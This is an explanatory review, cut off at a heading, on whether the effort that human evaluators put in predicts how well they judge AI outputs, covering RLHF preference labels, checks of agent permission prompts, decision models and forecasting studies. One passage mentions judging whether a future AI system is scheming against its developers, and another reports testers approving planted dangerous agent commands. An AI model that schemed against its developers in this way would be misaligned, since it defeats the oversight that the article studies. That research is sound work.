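# Does evaluator effort predict judgment quality in human oversight of AI?

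## What do effort and judgment quality mean when people oversee AI?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the work people do to understand what an AI system produces and to correct or stop the system. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-generated outputs for errors. Much of that control consists of judgment, in which an evaluator decides whether something an AI system has written or proposes to do is good, true or safe.

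Organisations that depend on evaluators want to know whose judgments to trust, but they usually cannot look up the right answer. They can see how long someone took, how much they clicked and how much they wrote, and may naturally treat these signs of effort as signs of accuracy. Much of the evidence on whether effort predicts accuracy comes from forecasting tournaments, crowdsourced labelling and expert review, which raise the same problem.

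### Three oversight jobs

Choosing the better of two chatbot answers is the job that has shaped chatbots most directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) includes two short poems about a goldfish that the same model wrote when asked to start every sentence with the letter g. Only one poem follows this rule, which anyone can check. If both had followed it, an evaluator would have to decide which poem was better without an answer key. The evaluator's verdict is a preference label, often a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

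Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference labels to train a language model. A developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions and has evaluators compare pairs of its answers. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, and in the usual version the predicted probability that people prefer A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. The probability is 50 percent when the scores are equal and about 73 percent when A leads by one point. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. Since the reward model generalises from the labelled pairs to answers no person has read, it can apply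 the evaluators' mistakes to those answers as well as their good judgment. Lambert explains that RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. AI systems also supply some of the preference labels, but outsiders do not know what share.

A second job is checking an AI-written report against its sources. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) compared investment reports by AI research tools with reports by professional analysts, and traced individual claims to the pages cited for them. If a report cites a web page for a company's earnings per share, an evaluator working by hand has to open the page, find the figure and check whether it matches the report, then go on to the next claim.

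The third is approving an action by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps by browsing websites or running commands. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys museum tickets and stops for the user's approval before it pays. If the agent has picked tickets for the wrong day, this is the user's last chance to catch the mistake before the purchase.

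### Why the right answer is missing or late

Ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of the evaluator. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that it may not exist for preference labels. The preferred answer only has to beat the alternative, and both may be wrong. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels record no preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people asked for an opinion often give one they do not hold, and an evaluator who must click A or B may do the same.

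For a factual report, the truth usually exists but takes too much work to establish. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepFact* that one difficult claim in a technical report can take hours to verify, and a report may contain hundreds. Some claims concern the future. Haque and colleagues, for example, could score target share prices only three and six months after the reports came out.

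An AI agent's approval prompt can leave out information a person needs to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes prompts that show a command but not its effect on the user's files. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

In some fields the wait is even longer or never ends. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked psychiatrists to rate AI answers to people in distress. The consequences of such an answer unfold over months and depend on facts about the person that the psychiatrist cannot see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how relevant an AI safety experiment is to whether a future system is scheming, or secretly working against its developers. Experts are likely to keep disagreeing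 about such judgments even after breaking the problem into smaller pieces.

Effort, by contrast, can be recorded immediately. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies track how researchers divide their time, including time spent reviewing AI outputs, and how many defects are later found in those outputs. They consider time records among the most feasible places to start and defect records the most work, since somebody has to define a defect, tag each output and wait for defects to turn up. This difference in work is the main reason people are tempted to use effort as a substitute for judgment quality.

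### What counts as a good judgment

Judgment quality means how close judgments come to the truth, or how many real errors they catch. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of judgments that match ground truth. Huang and colleagues measured it by hiding claims with known answers among those they gave to PhD-level specialists checking AI reports in their own fields. The specialists got 60.8 percent of these right. But accuracy depends heavily on the mix of items. About four in five of the hidden claims were unsupported, so if answers were scored only as supported or unsupported, someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored about 80 percent.

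Accuracy is even more misleading when errors are rare. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a user who approves every command is 99 percent accurate but catches no errors. Oversight studies therefore often report the share of errors caught and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good items that evaluators wrongly flag. An error that remains after review is an escaped error. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44 percent of the errors that researchers had planted in its ratings and raised false alarms on 10 percent of the correct ratings. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, had 1,053 paid testers work through permission prompts and replaced one prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude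 Code* (2026). The company published that figure while promoting an automatic replacement for such prompts, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so it may understate the care people take with their own files.

Some evaluators give a probability instead of a yes or no, and then calibration matters. An evaluator is well calibrated if, of all the claims she rates 80 percent likely to be true, about 80 percent are true. The usual score for probabilities is the Brier score, the squared error of the forecast:

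(p − o)²

The score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Lower scores are better. An evaluator who gives a claim an 80 percent chance of being true scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it is true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is false. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 on every claim. Researchers average the score over many forecasts, and some add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every figure.

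The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honesty. If a claim has probability q of being true and the evaluator reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report affects only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q. The score also rewards telling true claims from false ones, which calibration alone does not. If half of all claims are true, an evaluator who always reports 50 percent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which claims are true.

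When none of these measures is available, organisations often fall back on agreement between evaluators, which is a weaker measure because people can agree on a mistake. In a pilot for their study, Huang and colleagues saw second annotators from slightly different specialities defer to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more correct. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) similarly notes that two AI judges may both rate an answer as balanced when no expert would.

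Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. Three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues rated 360 AI answers, and their intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters agree about which answers are better, was between 0.09 and 0.30. Researchers commonly want at least 0.40. Interviews showed that each psychiatrist applied a coherent clinical philosophy and that the three philosophies conflicted. Checking whether one person is consistent over time doesn't help much either. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative", so her labels are stable but don't measure what the developer intended.

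### Effort and the signs of effort

Effort is the time, attention and work an evaluator puts into a judgment. Nobody observes it directly, so organisations rely on effort signals, which are observable things they take as signs of effort, though every common signal misses some part of it.

| Effort signal | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time on task | Minutes with the work open | Idle time; how hard the person was thinking |
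| Response time | Seconds from seeing one item to judging it | The person's usual speed; the difficulty of the item |
| Clicks and pages opened | Contact with the material | Whether the person understood it, or knew it already |
| Re-reading | Returns to a passage | Whether care or confusion sent the reader back |
| Length of explanation | Number of words | Padding; a good reason that fits in one line |
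| Changed answers | Visible revisions | Errors the person noticed and left standing |

Time is the most widely used signal of effort, but it can be too high or too low. It can include breaks, and it doesn't measure concentration. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers might spend fewer minutes on a task while putting more mental effort into reviewing AI outputs. Counting the changes evaluators make can also mislead. When the experts in *EduPanel* rated how far they agreed with AI outputs, they gave planted errors clearly lower marks than correct outputs. Yet they revised only 21 percent of their own ratings where the AI system was wrong, compared with 17 percent where it was right, so the revisions alone would suggest that they had hardly noticed the difference.

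### Three meanings of "effort predicts quality"

Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, check the same claims, half of them easy and half hard. The figures are invented.

| | Easy claims | Hard claims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 seconds, 95% right | 80 seconds, 85% right | 60 seconds, 90% right |
| Ben | 10 seconds, 80% right | 30 seconds, 60% right | 20 seconds, 70% right |

The between-evaluator relation is whether people who spend more effort on average are also more accurate on average. Here it is positive, because Ana takes longer on average than Ben and is right more often. The within-evaluator relation is whether one person is more accurate on the items they spend more effort on. Here it is negative for both Ana and Ben, because they take longer on hard claims and misjudge them more often. The drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary,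 can produce this pattern. The table does not show the causal effect of effort, which is how accuracy changes when the same person spends more or less effort on the same item. If Ben had to spend a full minute on each hard claim, his accuracy on them might rise to 75 percent, or it might stay at 60 percent if he doesn't know enough about the subject.

Real data mix these relations together. Evaluators differ in their usual speed, so *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for training reward models, compares response times only within one annotator. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) likewise separates stable differences between raters from changes in one rater during the work. People also choose how much effort to put into each task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, concludes that scrutiny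 of an agent depends on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. A programmer's slowest approvals may therefore be the riskiest, so a raw comparison of slow and fast approvals would partly measure risk.

The testers in Anthropic's study refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different testers at different points and do not show that individual testers grew careless. The study also did not report how long anyone looked at a prompt.

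Causal claims about effort require an experiment that changes only effort, and such experiments are rarer than they might seem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a redesigned display of an agent's work. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, with no meaningful change in accuracy, and were more confident in the agent's answer when they had missed an error. But the display changed along with the time spent, so the study can't isolate the effect of effort. With 12 participants, a moderate gain or loss in accuracy could also easily have gone undetected.

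The relation an organisation needs depends on what it plans to do. If it gives each person a fixed weight when it combines several judgments of the same item, the between-evaluator relation is enough. It can count Ana's vote for more than Ben's without knowing why she is better. If it weights each judgment by the time spent on it, the within-evaluator relation matters too. With these figures, weighting by time does harm because Ben's vote would carry a quarter of the weight of Ana's on easy claims but three eighths on hard ones, where he is closer to guessing.

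An organisation that uses effort to filter out evaluators needs to know that the least diligent ones judge worse than the rest. Whether effort predicts quality among the others matters little. To filter out single judgments, it needs to know how an evaluator's judgment quality varies with their effort on items of similar difficulty. Otherwise, it will mostly be separating easy items from hard ones. The choice of filter can change results a good deal. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from preference data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. They filtered by inconsistency rather than effort, but an effort filter would remove people from the same kind of data.

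Paying people for effort improves their judgment only if effort itself makes them more accurate. If Ana is accurate because she knows the subject, paying Ben to spend a minute on each claim will make him slower but not more accurate. An organisation can pay for results instead, using gold questions (items with known answers hidden among the rest) or peer prediction, which pays evaluators by how their answers relate to other people's. Even then, payment can only get people to use the ability they already have. Huang and colleagues told their specialists that full pay depended on passing hidden tests, and the specialists still got only 60.8 percent right. The study had no unpaid comparison group, so it can't show how much worse they would have done without the incentive.

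## Why can slower judgments be both better and worse?

The drift-diffusion model is psychologists' standard account of quick choices between two answers. It can reproduce Ana and Ben's pattern, in which the slower person is more accurate but each person's slower answers are less accurate than their faster ones. It does this with only two quantities: how clearly the evidence points to the right answer, and how much evidence a person wants before answering.

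### How evidence becomes a judgment

Suppose an evaluator has to say whether a claim in an AI-written report is true. In the model, she keeps a running total of the evidence, starting at zero. The total moves towards the right answer at an average rate v, the strength of the evidence, but random noise makes it fluctuate. She answers as soon as the total reaches +a, where her answer is right, or −a, where it is wrong. The boundary a measures her caution. A glaring mistake in the claim raises v, and so does knowing the subject. She has more control over a than over v, and she may lower a when she is in a hurry.

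How often she is right, and how long she takes, follow from formulas that Bogacz, Brown and colleagues present in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*. With one unit of noise, they are:

accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The accuracy formula means that when she stops, the odds that she is right are e^(2av) to 1. The time formula follows from this. The total ends at +a when she is right and at −a when she is wrong, so on average it ends at a × (2 × accuracy − 1). It moves v per unit of time, so dividing by v gives the average decision time. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(av), equals 2 × accuracy − 1. A recorded response time is longer than the decision time because it also includes reading the item and clicking the answer.

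A higher boundary makes the evaluator slower but more accurate, because the noise has longer to average out. This is the speed-accuracy trade-off. Stronger evidence makes her both faster and more accurate. So slower judgments will tend to be better if people differ mainly in caution, and worse if items differ mainly in difficulty.

### A worked reversal

In this example, a hasty evaluator has a = 1 and a cautious one has a = 2. Both judge easy items, where v = 1, and hard items, where v = 0.5. For the hasty evaluator on easy items, av is 1, so accuracy is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88 percent, and the mean time is tanh(1), or 0.76 in arbitrary units.

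| | Easy items (v = 1) | Hard items (v = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty evaluator (a = 1) | 88% right in 0.76 | 73% right in 0.92 |
| Cautious evaluator (a = 2) | 98% right in 1.93 | 88% right in 3.05 |

As with Ana and Ben, the within-evaluator relation is negative and the between-evaluator relation is positive.

When data from different evaluators are pooled without identifying who made each judgment, the correlation between time and accuracy can be positive or negative. Across the four averages in the table, it is +0.42. Suppose we replace the cautious evaluator with one who is only slightly more careful than the hasty one (a = 1.2). She gets 92 percent of easy items right with an average time of 1.00, and 77 percent of hard items right with an average time of 1.29. The correlation becomes −0.38. The items are the same, but the two evaluators now differ less in caution, so the difference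 between easy and hard items outweighs the difference between evaluators.

The way an organisation assigns work can also hide the benefit of care. If it sends the easy items to the hasty evaluator and the hard ones to the cautious evaluator, both get 88 percent right, but the cautious evaluator takes four times as long. A manager might well conclude that the extra time is wasted, even though the hasty evaluator would have got only 73 percent of the hard items right.

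People differ in skill too, and greater skill has the same effect as easier items. If two evaluators judge the same items with the same boundary, a = 1, but one draws evidence at a rate of 1 and the other at 0.5, the more skilled evaluator is right 88 percent of the time and takes 0.76 on average, while the less skilled one is right 73 percent of the time and takes 0.92. Across these evaluators, slower judgments are less accurate. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared 60 pairs of short stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. One very fast rater was an English major who reads professionally. That rater kept a steady pace, and a leave-one-out analysis did not find that this rater skewed the results. Story ratings have no ground truth, so the analysis can't show that the fast rater was accurate, but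 a rule excluding the fastest person would have removed a trained reader.

When there is no ground truth about which of two answers is better, the strength of the evidence is the strength of the evaluator's preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) therefore use response times to estimate that strength.

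### What the timing of a single judgment reveals

In the simple version of the model, with constant drift and a starting point midway between the boundaries, right and wrong answers take equally long for a given evaluator and item, as Majumdar and Bhaktha (2026) note in *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model*. If an organisation already knows the evaluator and the item's difficulty, an unusually long response time therefore doesn't help it predict whether the judgment is wrong. In this model, response time predicts errors only because it carries information about the item or the evaluator.

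If the cautious evaluator judges an unlabelled mix of equal numbers of easy and hard items, her wrong answers take 2.90 on average and her right ones 2.46, because most of her errors fall on hard items, which take longer. Bogacz and colleagues describe the same effect for any unnoticed variation in v. They also describe the opposite effect, which occurs when an evaluator sometimes starts out leaning towards one answer. The total then has less far to go to reach the boundary on that side, so her errors come quickly. A slow answer can therefore suggest an error from one evaluator and a correct judgment from another who tends to jump to conclusions.

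Some items take longer for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Majumdar and Bhaktha analysed the answers of 500 Canadian students to 12 mathematics items in PISA 2018, an international school assessment. About 70 percent of the students earned full credit on each of two items, but the median time was 38 seconds on one and 153 seconds on the other. Judging difficulty by response time would have made the second item seem much harder than the first.

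### Making people slower and watching them be slow

The model also predicts the causal effect of giving an evaluator more time on an item. If a deadline stops her after T units of time and she gives the answer the evidence then favours, her accuracy is Φ(v√T), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On hard items, with v = 0.5, she is right 69 percent of the time after 1 unit, 84 percent after 4 and 98 percent after 16. More time always helps as long as v is positive, but each equal gain in accuracy takes longer than the last. An item with half the evidence strength needs four times as long for the same accuracy.

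Experiments with deadlines show that more time can make judgments more accurate. In *Between-subjects speed-accuracy trade-off for a random dot motion task*, 400 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. They were split into eleven groups with different deadlines, most between 200 and 2,500 milliseconds, and accuracy on the trials they attempted rose with the time allowed. Because these judgments take only a second or two and the evidence is directly visible, the results provide little evidence about whether a reviewer gains from a second hour with a technical report.

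A time limit can make people less accurate even when their faster answers tend to be the more accurate ones. De Boeck, Chen and Davison, in *Spontaneous and imposed speed of cognitive test responses*, compared a cognitive test with a time limit on each item and the same test without one. The limit lowered accuracy, as the trade-off predicts. But within each version, faster answers were more accurate, though the strength of this relationship varied between items. De Boeck and colleagues suggest that people's mental capacity fluctuates during a test, and that they are both faster and more accurate when it is high. In the model's terms, v varies from one moment to the next. An organisation that only had records of people working at their own pace would have concluded that rushing does no harm.

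Ordinary records rarely separate these effects. Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?*, examined 29 data sets from cognitive tasks and found no consistent relation between taking a little longer than usual and being more accurate. Response time was also usually a weak predictor of whether an answer was right. These findings are compatible with the deadline experiments, because people who set their own pace may slow down when an item is hard, which can hide any benefit of the extra time.

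A simulation by Majumdar and Bhaktha separates two ways of being fast, thinking quickly and answering on less evidence. They simulated 1,000 people answering 20 test items and measured how well the answers revealed each person's ability. They used a variant of the diffusion model, in which people gather evidence until it reaches a boundary and then answer. Cutting everyone's thinking time by 40 percent without changing the answers left the typical error in the ability estimates at about 0.38, on a scale where people's abilities have a standard deviation of 1. Lowering the boundary by about half, so that people answered on less evidence, raised the error to 0.55. That was worse than keeping the original boundary and dropping half the items, which gave an error of 0.50. Recorded times alone can fail to distinguish people who think quickly from people who answer on less evidence.

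The best boundary depends on what an organisation wants from its evaluators. On easy items, the hasty evaluator in the table produces 1.16 right answers per unit of decision time and the cautious one 0.51. If both evaluators also need 20 units to read each item before deciding, the cautious one is slightly ahead, with about 45 right answers per 1,000 units against 42, because reading takes most of the time and hurrying the decision saves little time. Bogacz and colleagues prove that a best boundary exists for maximising right answers per unit of time, and for several other goals that put more weight on accuracy.

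### Routine tasks and demanding ones

Most oversight work takes minutes rather than seconds, and a single running total describes it only crudely. Large educational tests are closer to this work, because people read documents and solve multi-step problems while a computer records the time. *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving* (Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues, 2014) used data from the German field test of PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills. Interviewers took a laptop to the homes of 1,020 people aged 16 to 65, who worked without a time limit on a selection from a pool that included 49 reading tasks and 18 problem-solving tasks. In a typical reading task, people searched a list of preschool rules for the latest time children should arrive. The problem-solving tasks required them to work through simulated websites, email and spreadsheets.

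Taking longer went with a lower chance of being right on an average reading task and a higher chance on an average problem-solving task. The log-odds of a correct answer changed by −0.61 per unit of log time in reading and by +0.56 in problem solving. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, people who took twice as long had about a third lower odds of being right in reading and about 50 percent higher odds in problem solving. These estimates compare people on the same task and allow for their general skill, so they don't just reflect differences in task difficulty.

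Goldhammer and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the work people can do automatically. A practised reader decodes words and sentences without effort, so spending a long time on an easy text suggests that something has gone wrong. A new problem requires planning and checking, which take time even for skilled people. The problem-solving tasks were also much harder. An average person had a 33 percent chance of solving an average task, compared with 65 percent in reading.

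Within each field, the effect of time was more positive for harder tasks and less skilled people. The figures below come from worked examples for particular combinations of person and task.

| | Reading | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled person, easy task | −1.90 | −0.62 |
| Less skilled person, hard task | +0.55 | +1.69 |

Whether slower judgments are better or worse depends more on how difficult the task is for that person than on its subject. If this carries over to oversight, extra time would suggest a better judgment when a generalist checks an unfamiliar legal argument, and a worse one when a programmer approves a routine command.

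How evaluators divide their time also matters. In a task called "Job Search", 182 people looked through search results for job sites that required neither a fee nor registration. Total time had no clear relation to success (−0.29, not statistically significant). More time on the two pages that met the criteria was associated with success (+0.96), while more time on the list of results was associated with failure (−1.78). Time on the irrelevant pages made no clear difference. Two people who spent the same total time could therefore have very different chances of being right. A log of total time would not show this difference, although a log of pages opened might. However, the result comes from one task, and the researchers knew in advance which pages mattered, which an organisation checking new AI output usually doesn't know.

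Goldhammer and colleagues didn't control how fast people worked, and they say their study can't show that time caused success. Motivated people may both take longer and think harder. Majumdar and Bhaktha compared early and late answers to the same item among Canadian students of similar ability. Late answers earned full credit more often, by 3.6 percentage points among students whose ability was above the item's difficulty and by 11.2 points among those below it. This fits the finding that time helps most when the task is hard for the person, although Majumdar and Bhaktha's own model had predicted that late answers would be worse among the weaker students. Leaving out the fastest 20 percent of answers, some of which were probably guesses by students who had given up, cut the gap from 11.2 to 6.8 points. Also leaving out one item that asked for a written answer cut it to 3.3. Much of the apparent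 benefit of time came from people who hardly tried and from the time it takes to write a complete answer.

More time can go with better performance over a whole test but worse performance on a single task. The OECD's *Beyond Proficiency*, which compares the countries that took part in PIAAC, found that more overall time on the assessment was associated with better average performance in literacy and numeracy. In the German field test, however, longer times on a given reading task were associated with errors. People who take a whole test seriously may spend longer on it and do better. The OECD also points out that the main survey gave harder items to people who had shown more proficiency, and that those items could take longer. Similarly, the best reviewers in an organisation could take longer if they are given the hardest cases.

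### Searching for errors

Choosing between two answers differs from reading a 20-page report to find out whether it contains a mistake. The evaluator doesn't know where to look, and the main risk is that she stops before she reaches the error. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, describes the checking of AI drafts with a formula from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects, which goes back to work by Koopman in 1946:

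s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/k)

Here V is the time spent checking, k is the mean time to find an error that is there, and s(V) is the chance of finding it within time V. The formula follows from assuming that the evaluator searches steadily and gets no better idea of where the error is as she goes, so each minute gives her the same chance of finding it if she hasn't already.

Suppose k is five minutes. An evaluator then catches 63 percent of errors in the first five minutes, another 23 percent in the next five, 9 percent in the five after that and 3 percent in the next five. Every additional three and a half minutes halves the share of errors still uncaught. Doubling the checking time from 5 to 10 minutes raises the share caught from 63 to 86 percent, but doubling it from 20 to 40 raises it only from 98 percent to nearly 100. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error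 would do.

Skill can reverse the relation here as well, because it lowers k. A specialist with a k of two minutes finds 92 percent of errors in five minutes, while a newcomer with a k of ten minutes finds 63 percent in ten. The newcomer works twice as long and misses more than four times as many errors, though both would find more if they continued.

The curve is an assumption about how people search, and Lijo reports no new data on human checkers. It rises fastest at the very start, which may be wrong for material that takes time to understand. Lijo also tried other curves from the Weibull family, which let the chance of finding an error rise or fall as checking goes on. If each curve is scaled to reach 63 percent at five minutes, the exponential curve puts the share of errors found after one minute at 18 percent. With a Weibull shape of 2, where the chance rises, the share is 4 percent,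 so a quick look finds very little and the returns grow before they shrink. With a shape of 0.5, where the obvious errors turn up early and the rest are hard to find, the share is 36 percent after one minute but still only 86 percent after twenty. The formula for s(V) also leaves out false alarms, so it would not show whether an evaluator who keeps looking starts to flag things that are correct, as may happen.

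### When more time gains nothing

All of this assumes that the evaluator would recognise an error on reaching it. If she knows too little, she will miss some errors however long she spends. For example, a reviewer who can't read a statistical table won't find a mistake in it by rereading it. A simple way to model this is to multiply s(V) by the share of errors she can recognise. If that share is 60 percent and k is five minutes, she finds 52 percent of all errors in ten minutes and 59 percent in twenty, and can never find more than 60 percent.

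When an evaluator lacks the knowledge to choose between two answers, v is zero. The accuracy formula then gives 50 percent for any boundary, and the mean decision time becomes a², as Sawarni and colleagues note. The cautious evaluator, with a = 2, would spend 4 units on such an item, longer than on any item in the table. Judged by effort, these would look like her most conscientious judgments, even though they would be no more accurate than chance.

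The evidence may also mislead her, for instance when a false claim comes with a fluent explanation and a plausible citation. In the model, v is then negative. At v = −0.5, the hasty evaluator is right 27 percent of the time and the cautious one only 12 percent, because weighing misleading evidence for longer makes the wrong answer more likely. Careful thought sometimes corrects a tempting mistake, but only by bringing in something new, such as a calculation or another source. *Slower is not always better* (Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues, 2017) concluded that skimping on thought plays only a limited role even in the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong.

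## Do forecasters who put in more effort forecast better?

Forecasters can look for new information for months before an event, and researchers can score every forecast once the outcome is known. Forecasting tournaments therefore provide both records of how much work people did and ground truth, a combination that oversight data usually lack. Most of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that won a tournament run between 2011 and 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies.

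### Two years of geopolitical forecasts

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed the project's first two years. It included 743 forecasters who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. IARPA set 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January 9 and April 1, 2012. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average. Forecasters chose which questions to answer and could change their probabilities until each question closed.

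Forecasters who answered at least 25 questions in a season were paid a flat $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, plus $100 for coming back. Neither accuracy nor extra effort earned them more money. The team recalculated each forecaster's Brier score whenever a question closed and showed it to them. Leaderboards displayed the best scores, so forecasters could gain a reputation for accuracy.

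The project added up the squared errors for all outcomes, so its Brier scores run from 0 (best) to 2. The average forecaster scored 0.30, while giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.53. Because forecasters could pick easy questions, Mellers and colleagues standardised the scores within each question, comparing each person with others who answered it. This largely prevents differences in difficulty from distorting the relation between effort and accuracy across forecasters.

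They recorded three effort signals: the number of forecasts a person made per question, the time spent viewing a question before forecasting, and the number of questions attempted. A negative figure means more effort went with greater accuracy.

| Effort signal | Correlation with Brier score | Coefficient in a joint regression |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question (updating) | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| Deliberation time | −0.30 | −0.13 |
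| Questions attempted | 0.07 (not significant) | Not significant |

The joint regression also included intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and teamwork. In it, a forecaster one standard deviation above average in deliberation time, and average in everything else, had a Brier score 0.13 standard deviations better than average. Mellers and colleagues measured deliberation time only in the second year and used its logarithm, so the figures concern proportional differences, such as taking twice as long.

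Behaviour during the tournament predicted accuracy better than tests taken beforehand. The best prediction from updating and deliberation together correlated 0.54 with people's actual scores, compared with 0.31 for intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together. But most of the 0.54 came from updating, which alone accounts for 24 percent of the variation in scores. Adding deliberation raises this to 29 percent.

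Forecasters who attempted more questions were no more accurate, and they tended to spend less time on each one (a correlation of −0.25).

### Did deliberation make people more accurate?

The tournament included an experiment that varied teamwork, not deliberation time. The researchers randomly assigned some people to work alone and others to teams of about 15, who shared news articles and argued about the evidence. Team members were more accurate (a correlation of −0.30 with Brier score) and deliberated longer (0.28). The random assignment shows that teamwork improved accuracy, but the extra time may have been a by-product rather than part of the reason. For example, people who spent five minutes reading a teammate's argument may have benefited from its content, and might have gained nothing from thinking alone for the same time.

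Teamwork explains only part of the correlation between deliberation and accuracy. Adjusting for team membership, using the published correlations, weakens it from −0.30 to about −0.23. The other variables in the joint regression, including updating, account for the rest of the change to −0.13.

Intelligence doesn't explain much of the link between deliberation time and accuracy either, since deliberation time was almost unrelated to scores on the reasoning tests. However, people who had taken longer over a pattern-recognition test before the tournament also became slightly better forecasters (−0.12). Long deliberation may be partly a habit of careful people, so making careless people spend longer on a question might not improve their forecasts much. Nobody in the study was assigned a deliberation time, so the causal effect remains unknown.

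### What updating adds

The association between updating and accuracy disappeared when Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question, but the other associations, including the one with deliberation, remained strong. The association with updating grew stronger when they scored only each person's last forecast.

Later news alone can produce this pattern. Suppose two people each give an event a 60 percent chance on the first day of a 100-day question, and it eventually happens. One never updates the forecast, while the other reads the news and moves to 90 percent after 50 days. If we count the squared error for one outcome only, the first person scores 0.16 throughout. The second scores 0.16 for the first half and 0.01 for the second, so their average error is lower, at 0.085, even though both initial judgments were equally good.

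*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examined updating more closely, over all four years of the tournament. It followed 515 people who worked alone, measuring their habits on half of the questions they answered and their accuracy on the other half. How often people updated was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecasts, but it was the best predictor of the accuracy of their last ones. Frequent updaters also logged in more often and clicked on more news links, so the number of updates seems to reflect real work.

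Other signs of activity were less useful. Forecasters sometimes returned to a question and entered the same probability again, which would count as effort if effort were measured by visits. Forecasters who did this more often also logged in more, but they were slightly less accurate than others whose changes were similar in number and size. The regression predicts a Brier score of 0.35 for someone who re-enters an old forecast 1 percent of the time and 0.37 for someone who does so 37 percent of the time.

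The size of people's changes predicted their scores as strongly as the number of changes did. The regression predicts a score of 0.33 for someone whose typical change is 10 percentage points and a worse score, 0.39, for someone whose typical change is 31 points. It predicts the same two scores for people who make 2.8 and 1.1 forecasts per question. But people who made small changes were no more active overall than those who made large ones. They did better on tests of fluid intelligence, and most of their advantage was already present in their first forecasts, which needed less correction. Small changes were mainly a sign of skill, and telling everyone to make them would probably reduce accuracy. When Atanasov and colleagues shrank people's changes by 30 percent in a simulation, the final forecasts became up to 4 percent worse.

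Updating more often may also help less when forecasters already update frequently. Each season, the project named the top 2 percent of forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. They averaged 5.1 forecasts per question, compared with 2.0 in the main sample, and the link between updating frequency and accuracy was weaker among them.

*Forecasters Who Think Again Are More Accurate* (Karvetski, 2022) used data from a public contest with 25 questions and 2,274 forecasters. It compared first forecasts with updated forecasts that other people made on the same question on the same day. The updated forecasts were more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.278, against 0.362 for first forecasts. Both groups could read the same news, so later news can't explain the gap. However, people who return to a question may be better forecasters, or may have followed it for longer.

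Karvetski also compared forecasters with themselves, using 1,921 cases in which someone revised a forecast within 30 days. Same-day revisions improved forecasts the most on average. Comments on these revisions suggest that some people had misread the question or entered their answer incorrectly, some had been persuaded by other forecasters, and some had done more research. Because the same person judged the same item twice, this comparison is closer to the question that matters for oversight, which is whether more effort improves a given evaluator's judgments. But people chose when to revise, presumably when they suspected a problem, so asking everyone to revise every judgment could gain much less. The study is also a white paper from Good Judgment Inc, a forecasting company, about a contest that promoted the book *Think Again* and sent participants tips recommending frequent updates.

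### When the scoring rule takes account of time

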